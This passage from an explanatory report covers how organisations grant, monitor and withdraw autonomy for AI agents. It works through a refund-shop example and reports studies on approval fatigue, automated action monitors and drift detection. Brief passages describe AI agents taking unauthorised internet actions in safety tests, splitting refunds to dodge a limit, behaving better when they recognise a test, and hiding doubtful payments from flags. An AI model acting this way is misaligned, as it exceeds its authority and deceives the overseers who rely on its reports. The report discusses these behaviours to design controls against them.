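Supporting that figure by testing the agent alone would take 300,000 trials without a failure. The two numbers can be multiplied here because a program with no faults never fails, whichever requests the agent gets wrong. Multiplying would be wrong for two ordinary programs, because they might fail on the same requests. The weak point is the 1 per cent, which is an expert's judgement rather than a measured frequency.

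A staged rollout adds evidence from real customers while exposing few of them to possible errors. The shop might give the agent level 3 powers over a random 5 per cent of small refunds, about 20 a day, and double the share after each good week. Since no refund can exceed $50, the first stage risks at most about $1,000 a day. The rollout is useful for discovering kinds of request that the testers never imagined, but the first week contains only 140 refunds, too few to measure rare errors well.

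The shop can then set out its reasoning as a safety argument, in which each claim rests on stated evidence. For example, it might claim that no customer can receive more than they paid, because every refund passes through the payment program. The evidence would include a review of the code, attempts to exceed the limit, and a list of the agent's permissions. A written argument lets a critic look for gaps, such as the possibility that the agent can also issue gift cards through another program.

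Sometimes the missing step is a boundary that people assumed was there. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic about models that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during safety tests. In some cases, an outside company had misconfigured its test environment, leaving it with internet access. A safety argument needs evidence that someone has tried to cross each boundary, because a diagram of a boundary isn't evidence that it works.

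### Requirements that rise with autonomy

Two of the four recommendations by Rabanser and colleagues concern decisions like the shop's. They recommend that organisations set minimum scores for reliability and safety before moving an agent from a closed trial to real work, as aviation regulators do before an aircraft system enters service. They also recommend that the requirements rise with the agent's autonomy.

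Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), addressed to the US government's standards agency, describes an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two. This inconsistency is unfair to the customers it refuses, and it is a security weakness because a customer can ask again. If each attempt independently has a 60 per cent chance of success, 94 per cent of customers who try three times will get the money. An agent that wrongly approves an ineligible request 3 per cent of the time has a 26 per cent chance of approving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The airline should therefore make a decision binding on later requests about the same booking.

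The response also notes a Canadian ruling that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, so a company cannot expect to pass the blame to its agent. The response suggests requiring 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliability for unattended work in critical areas such as infrastructure. It gives no figures for ordinary business uses, though it says a chatbot handling money needs stricter limits than an internal research assistant. An older model is IEC 61508, an international standard that sets lower permitted failure probabilities for equipment whose failure would do more harm. At its strictest level, according to Rabanser and colleagues, the probability of a dangerous failure must be below 1 in 100,000.

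The recommendation is sound if "reliability" includes the whole failure profile, but too strict if it means accuracy alone. The refund agent can reasonably pay small refunds without approval at 97 per cent accuracy, since each mistaken refund costs little and a clerk can cancel it. At level 4 the shop would need better evidence about large and irreversible errors, which a rise from 97 to 98 per cent accuracy would not provide.

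### When there are too few reviewers

Clerks' time is limited, and they do not catch everything. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models how much review an organisation needs. Let s be the share of cases the agent gets right by itself, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches when looking at them, and r the share of cases reviewed. The share that is right after review is:

Delivered quality = s + (1 − s) × c × r

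To reach a target quality q, the organisation must review at least this share:

r ≥ (q − s) ÷ ((1 − s) × c)

Suppose the shop wants 99 per cent of refunds to be right, the agent gets 97 per cent right, and clerks catch 70 per cent of the errors they see. The clerks would have to review 95 per cent of refunds. If they caught only 60 per cent of errors, the formula would give 111 per cent, so even reviewing every refund would miss the target. In that case, Azevedo advises against delegating under the current design. The shop would have to improve the agent or the review, or give the agent an easier part of the job.

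The formula assumes that reviewers look at a typical mix of cases, so the result changes when a system is good at telling its likely errors from its correct decisions. The refund agent flags 5 per cent of its approvals, and these contain two-thirds of the errors, so clerks who check only those will remove 47 per cent of all errors. If they chose approvals at random, they would have to check two-thirds of them to remove as many errors.

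Azevedo also identifies a problem called masking, in which human corrections hide the agent's errors. At level 2, clerks review every refund, and the shop delivers the right result 99.1 per cent of the time. A manager who sees only that figure might conclude that the agent no longer needs the clerks, but without them errors would rise from 9 in every 1,000 refunds to 30. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy based on corrected results granted 36 per cent too much authority. The shop can easily avoid this by recording what the agent proposed before anyone changed it and basing the agent's autonomy on that record.

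The model also includes an "autonomy buffer", the margin between the best quality a system can deliver and the quality it must deliver, after a deduction for the complexity of the work. In a reconstructed software project, this buffer was 0.064. If quality fell by 0.012 per period, the buffer would last about 5.3 periods before a person needed to intervene.

The model's formula for allocating work is hard to accept as it stands. It gives the largest share to tasks that the agent gets right about 75 per cent of the time, and less than a third as much to tasks it gets right 99 per cent of the time. Azevedo argues that review does the most good on moderately difficult tasks. That supports concentrating reviewers there, but a firm deciding what an agent may do unsupervised would surely start with the tasks the agent does best.

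The evidence for the model is also limited. In the model, outcomes are only right or wrong, agents do not adapt to their reviewers, and the catch rate never changes. The simulations use the same assumptions as the formulas, so their agreement shows that the mathematics is consistent, not that real offices behave this way. Azevedo acknowledges these limits. The review formula and the warning about masking are still useful because a firm can check both against its own records.

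### Justified delegation

Zhu and Cai offer a criterion but no formula. They define "justified delegation" as the largest class of tasks for which a system can show that it is competent enough, stays within limited authority, reveals the results and side effects of its actions, and returns to a safe state when its assumptions fail. Their definition of the system includes the software around the model, the environment it works in, and the person or institution that gives it authority, so a grant of autonomy does not automatically carry over when one of these changes.

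They want software to enforce the limits, because an instruction such as "handle refunds" leaves too much unspecified. A permission would name what the agent may use, the operations it may perform, the maximum value, an expiry date and any approval it needs. The shop's level 3 permission might allow refunds of up to $50 each to the original card, for orders from the past 30 days, until the end of the month. If the agent passed part of the job to another agent, that agent could receive the same powers or fewer.

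Under this criterion, a more capable agent may warrant less authority than a weaker one if its actions are harder to check. For example, the shop might let a simple program refund undelivered parcels automatically, because the courier's records confirm each case, but still require approval for a much more capable agent that negotiates compensation by phone.

Zhu and Cai describe justified delegation as a heuristic, not a tested law or a score. It does not specify how much competence is enough, so the shop has to decide that from its costs. The criterion is most useful for identifying reasons to refuse a grant of autonomy. For example, an agent fails it if it leaves no independent record of its actions, even if its test scores are high.

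### How users of coding agents extend approval

People often grant autonomy as they gain experience, without setting a formal requirement. Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. New users let it work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. According to a summary, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong.

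The study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It attributes the gradual increase in freedom to growing trust, but notes that some users may have been changing a default setting they disliked. Trust of this kind is also a poor way to detect silent errors, since a user who has seen no trouble in 500 sessions may have an excellent agent or one whose mistakes have not yet come to light.

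Requiring human approval for every step offers less protection than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. In coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one request partway through with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

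This decline is approval fatigue, and it contradicts Azevedo's assumption of a constant catch rate. If the shop's clerks caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, reviewing every refund would raise accuracy from 97 to 97.4 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. A firm should still test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting wrong proposals, as it would plant faults to test an agent.

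Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so human review would have added very little.

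The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant permission requests, but notes that it would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in longer unattended sessions, so independent replication would be valuable. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

People may pay more attention to each question if they are asked fewer. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Some of the rejected plans were probably a matter of taste rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. Level 3 has a similar advantage for the shop, since clerks would see only the 120 large or doubtful refunds among the 500 proposed that day.

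### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but does not specify how robust. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must perform consistently throughout their life and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions.

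Under the article, robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback is one way to comply but is not required in every system. The article sets no number for any part of the failure profile and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

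The obligations do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. The original date for these uses was 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A refund agent would normally fall outside the high-risk category, so the shop would have to set its own requirements even after those dates.

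### Pressure on the thresholds

Thresholds create an incentive to game them. An agent that may refund $50 without approval could settle a $180 claim with four refunds of $45, so the limit should apply to each order and customer as well as to each payment. Suppliers can also game the tests used to approve an agent. If the true rate of severe errors is 0.1 per cent, a batch of 3,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of containing none. A supplier who runs five batches and reports only the best has a 23 per cent chance of being able to report a batch with no severe errors. The shop should fix the number of trials beforehand and ask for every result.

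Commercial pressure works in the same direction. The manager whose budget improves by $660 a day at level 3 is badly placed to decide whether the missing alarm matters. Someone else should sign the decision and have the power to refuse it. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that companies could use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early, by treating a necessary condition as sufficient.

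Too much caution also does harm. If the agent is fit for level 3 and the shop keeps it at level 2, the shop loses about $240,000 a year and customers wait longer for refunds. Clerks also have to approve hundreds of routine refunds a day, which may make them worse at noticing the bad ones. Anyone who refuses a higher level should therefore state which result fell short and which test would change the decision.

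### Good degradation and good aims

An agent can degrade gracefully while working towards the wrong goal. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue aims its user does not share. Suppose training rewarded the refund agent for satisfied customers, and it learned to approve doubtful claims from anyone who threatens a bad review. It might do this consistently under every kind of stress, and its confidence that the customer will be satisfied might be well calibrated.

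The agent's aims also affect what the tests can prove. The 3/n rule assumes that the agent behaves the same way in real work as in trials. If it can recognise a test and behaves better during one, 3,000 clean trials are weak evidence of what it will do with real money. Its flags are vulnerable too, because an agent that aimed to get a payment through would have no reason to mark it as doubtful.

A payment limit that the agent cannot change and a bank record that it cannot edit work whatever the agent is trying to do. The less the shop knows about an agent's aims, the more it should base the agent's autonomy on such controls and the less on the agent's own reports.

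## Watching for silent drift and withdrawing autonomy

A system is granted autonomy based on tests of one version under stated conditions, but the system and the conditions can both change as soon as the next day. The model or the prompt may change, or a tool may start returning dates in a new format. If the system handles refunds, customers may learn that writing "arrived damaged" nearly always gets them one.

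*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence, which helps explain why approval expires. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and in date, and applicable if the system and its surroundings still match the conditions in which it was collected. If a shop tests its agent on 3,000 refunds in March and replaces the model in April, the results are still a true record of the March trial, but they no longer apply to the agent that is paying refunds.

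Learned systems often get worse over time, though this is not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found some loss of performance in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The paper warns against reading that figure as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

### What each kind of monitoring misses

Most software monitoring counts error messages, which a drifting model does not produce. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts the usual time to detect such drift at anywhere from 24 hours to several weeks. The shop has five better signals to choose from:

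| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | New kinds of request, missing data | A change in the right answers | Same day |
| The agent's confidence | More cases that the agent finds doubtful | Confident errors | Same day |
| Fixed test tasks | Changes to the model, prompt or tools | New kinds of request, and faults that only real traffic meets | Same day |
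| Audited samples | Any error that a reviewer can recognise | Rare errors, and mistakes that reviewers share | Days |
| Outcomes, such as complaints | Harm that people notice and report | Wrong refunds, since few customers complain about free money | Weeks or months |

Quick signals are useful as early warnings. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation. Although nobody changed the systems' settings, their calibration drifted, often before their discrimination measurably declined. Missing inputs and late data gave early signs of trouble, while outcome monitoring lagged because staff took time to record patients' outcomes.

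But a quick signal can stay normal while the answers get worse, as with the new accounting rule for software. In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Okunola explains that indirect monitoring may miss drift that matters to patients, while direct monitoring needs confirmed outcomes that a hospital may not have. Regulators in the United States and Europe urge hospitals to monitor but do not specify how.

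Good scores on fixed test tasks can also stop predicting good results in real use. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates this failure for companies that release changes to a language-model system based on test scores. A monitor watching the companies' live experiments detected the failure in only 1.7 per cent of runs. The paper proposes measuring real outcomes for some of the changes that a company has already released on test scores alone.

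### A weekly audit

Suppose the shop has grown, and its agent now pays 20,000 small refunds a week, of which 2 per cent are wrong. Each week reviewers check a random sample of 200 and expect to find about four errors. If the error rate then doubles to 4 per cent, the sample will contain about eight errors on average.

Chance moves the count up and down, so the shop needs a threshold. If the alarm sounds at nine or more errors, it sounds falsely in about 2 per cent of normal weeks, or roughly once a year. After the change, it sounds in about 41 per cent of weeks, so detecting the change takes about 2.5 weeks on average (1 ÷ 0.41). The agent makes 400 extra errors in each of those weeks, nearly 1,000 in all.

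This rule ignores earlier weeks, so audits that find seven, eight and eight errors in a row never set it off. A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score:

New score = old score + 1 if the refund is wrong − 0.029, but never below 0

The deduction of 0.029 per refund lies between the normal error rate of 0.02 and the feared rate of 0.04, and comes to 5.8 over a week's 200 audited refunds. At the normal rate, errors add only about four to the score each week, so it keeps falling back towards zero. If the rate doubles, they add about eight and the score climbs by about 2.2 a week. With an alarm at 5.6, the test gives about as many false alarms as the simple threshold.

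| Method | One false alarm about every | Mean delay if errors rise to 4% | Extra errors by then | Mean delay if errors rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 audits, alarm at 9 errors | 50 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 980 | 6.7 weeks |
| 200 audits, running score | 50 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 820 | 5.2 weeks |
| 400 audits, alarm at 15 errors | 62 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 630 | 4.4 weeks |
| 400 audits, running score | 50 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 490 | 3.4 weeks |

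The running score costs nothing extra. If a review costs $2, doubling the audit costs about $20,800 a year. If errors double once a year, the larger audit prevents roughly 350 of them, so it pays for itself only if each error costs about $60 or more. The average small refund is $25, so on these figures the shop should adopt the running score and keep auditing 200.

These delays assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they miss 30 per cent, they will find an average of 5.6 errors a week after the change instead of eight, and an alarm set at nine will take about nine weeks to sound. Lowering the threshold to seven cuts the delay to about three weeks. The shop can find the right threshold only by measuring how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

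A random audit is also nearly useless for detecting rare, severe errors. If such errors rise from one refund in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the agent makes 18 more of them a week, but the auditors see only about one every five weeks. Operators therefore also need reports from the people affected and hard limits on payments.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects the monitoring of language models to the tradition of Page's work, which seeks the shortest detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. However, alarm thresholds do not transfer well between models. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers developed drift alarms for long dialogues on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum test detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler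 rule caught 11 and 16, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. In other dialogues in the study, quality began to fall from the first turn, leaving no healthy period for comparison. The shop should therefore take its normal error rate from the trial that justified granting autonomy, because the first weeks of live work may already include some decline.

### An algorithm whose accuracy stayed the same

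The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs to estimate each patient's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Its developers trained it on records from 2016, and it went live in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, compared its scores with what happened to more than five million veterans a year, counting roughly the top tenth of scores as high risk:

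| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who went into hospital or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| All patients who did | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Patients whom the algorithm classified correctly | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The algorithm produced about 18,000 more false positives at the end of the period than at the start. Monitoring accuracy alone would have shown no change, because the algorithm correctly identified fewer high-risk patients but more low-risk ones, and the two shifts cancelled out.

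Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the scores from 2016 to 2018. The decline came around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, about a year after the launch. Most of it seems to reflect a change in how often patients went into hospital. The share of patients who went into hospital or died fell by about a fifth, both overall and among those rated high-risk. The algorithm still flagged about 48 per cent of the patients who went into hospital or died. Retraining it without the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift. Flagging fewer patients might be a better remedy, which is a reason to look for the cause of a decline before retraining.

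### Two declines at Anthropic

In August 2025 three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models lowered the quality of some answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) dates the earliest to 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. On 25 and 26 August, engineers introduced two more faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the misrouted share peaked at 16 per cent on 31 August.

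Anthropic's tests missed a decline in Claude's output quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and overlapping faults produced contradictory complaints. According to the company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped it find the causes. Anthropic corrected the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began.

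The problem would have been hard to see in the average success rate at first. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the rate would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, and an audit of 200 requests would have contained one or two of them. The harm was also concentrated, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

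Anthropic responded by writing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who thought the obvious omission was unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time.

The next case suggests that unit tests would not have been enough. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made its coding agent worse although the models' weights stayed the same:

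- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released code to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion repeated at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the models to keep their messages short. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

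The forgetting bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. The instruction about length had also passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop. A drop that small is hard to detect, because a tester would need about 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall from 80 to 77 per cent.

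Users again noticed the problems before tests detected them, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the agent's standing instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the exact version customers use. Programs that called the models directly were unaffected, so a firm that checked only whether the underlying model had changed would have missed all three problems.

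### Tying authority to current evidence

Shajari proposes software that works out an agent's permissions again whenever something relevant changes. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling on its powers and a policy stating what evidence each power requires. The agent can alter neither. When a change occurs, the software takes these steps:

1. Find the evidence that depended on the old conditions.
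2. Check which claims about the agent the remaining evidence still supports.
3. Apply the policy to those claims to get the current permissions, which may never exceed the ceiling.
4. If the permissions have changed, give them a new version number.
5. Reject any action that the agent got approved under an earlier number.

The last step deals with work in progress. Suppose the agent queues an approved trade, and its limit drops before the trade goes out. Without the version number, the queue would send a trade that the agent is no longer allowed to make.

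Shajari tested a prototype on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. In normal markets, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the test switched to unfamiliar market conditions, the earlier evaluation was still valid but no longer applied, so the agent could only propose practice trades of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. It regained its earlier permissions when normal conditions returned. In a separate test, the gateway blocked an order approved under the old permissions before it reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the permissions, as intended.

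Whether an agent keeps its autonomy depends as much on the policy as on the evidence. Given the same facts, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live with a $5,000 limit. Someone still has to choose the policy, though the software makes that choice explicit.

The prototype also does not detect drift, which is the hardest part. In the tests, it was told what had changed, and if nobody observes a change, the agent keeps its powers. People must list in advance which evidence depends on which conditions. A new version number cannot reverse a payment that an outside bank has already accepted. Shajari, who has applied for patents in this area, tested only one trading system and did not compare it with any rival design.

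### Rules for the shop

The shop can combine this approach with its audit. At level 3 the agent pays refunds of up to $50 after a 24-hour hold, and at level 2 it only drafts them for clerks.

| Trigger | Response | Refunds in progress | What restores level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alarm | Check 1,000 more refunds; drop to level 2 if 29 or more are wrong | Extend the hold until the check is complete | A known cause, a repair, and 28 or fewer errors in 1,000 new drafts |
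| New model, prompt or tool | Drop to level 2 for the work it affects | Clerks review refunds that the new version approved | The new version passes the original tests |
| A payment breaks a hard limit | Suspend all payments at once | Cancel every refund in the hold and review each one | A repair, and failed attempts to break the limit again |
| No audit results for two weeks | Drop to level 2 | Clerks review a sample from the gap | A working audit, and acceptable results for the missing weeks |

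Software can apply the reductions automatically, since waiting for a meeting would add to the damage. A person should approve each return to level 3, under the same rules as the first grant. The hold makes a reduction much more useful, because about 2,900 refunds are waiting at any time, and at a 4 per cent error rate around 114 of them are wrong and still easy to cancel.

An audit alarm leads to a larger check because many alarms will be false. If the error rate doubles about once a year, and the alarm also goes off by chance about once a year, half of all alarms are false. Adding monitors makes false alarms more frequent. Ten independent monitors that each give a false alarm in 2 per cent of weeks will together give at least one in 18 per cent of weeks. The larger check of 1,000 distinguishes real alarms from false ones well. An agent with a 2 per cent error rate passes it about 97 per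 cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for an agent with a 4 per cent error rate.

A payment that breaks a hard limit justifies immediate suspension, because that should never happen by chance. But Shajari warns that an attacker could deliberately trigger reductions in autonomy to stop an agent from working. A gang that flooded the shop with strange claims might halt refunds for everyone, so a person should review the cause of a reduction even when the software made it.

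Restoring autonomy too easily leads to rapid switching between levels. Suppose the shop returned the agent to level 3 after any week with fewer than nine errors in the audit. An unrepaired agent, still making errors at the doubled rate, would qualify in 59 per cent of weeks. It would regain level 3 after less than two weeks on average, then lose it again, leaving clerks and customers unsure who was deciding refunds. The table therefore requires a repair and a larger sample. For the same reason, Shajari suggests that demotion may need to be faster than promotion.

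Setting the thresholds for different responses too close together causes a similar problem. *AEGIS*, a system for governing medical AI that learns after approval, was demonstrated on public sepsis data. It rejects a new version that detects less than 65 per cent of cases and sends one that detects between 65 and 66 per cent to clinicians for review. If the test set contained 400 patients with sepsis, that range would cover only four patients. In a live audit with a new sample each week, chance alone would move an unchanged system's score back and forth across it.

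### When nobody can take the work back

Dropping to level 2 works only if enough clerks are available. If a review takes three minutes, 20,000 refunds a week take 1,000 hours, or 25 full-time clerks. A shop that has kept only five clerks can review 4,000 a week, and the other 16,000 customers wait. Under that pressure, managers may ignore the alarm or tell the clerks to approve everything.

The shop can often withdraw only part of the agent's autonomy. Suppose the extra errors all come from claims of damaged goods, which make up 3,000 of the 20,000 refunds. The check of 1,000 refunds would contain about 150 such claims, with about 23 errors among them instead of the usual three, so the shop could easily see where the extra errors came from. Five clerks can take back those 3,000 claims while the agent keeps paying the other refunds. If the fault affects every kind of refund, the shop needs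 another plan, agreed in advance, such as hiring temporary staff or having customers wait longer.

When a system works without human review, hospitals and other operators lose a source of evidence about its performance. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting software report normal X-rays in the United Kingdom without a radiologist. Hospitals usually check quality by looking for discrepancies in radiologists' reports, which they could no longer do for those images. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal. According to the article, hospitals probably could not rely on incident reports, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices.

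Such re-reading also keeps people in practice. The shop's weekly audit takes ten hours, so if all five clerks share it equally, each spends two hours a week deciding refunds. They should decide each case before they see the agent's answer.
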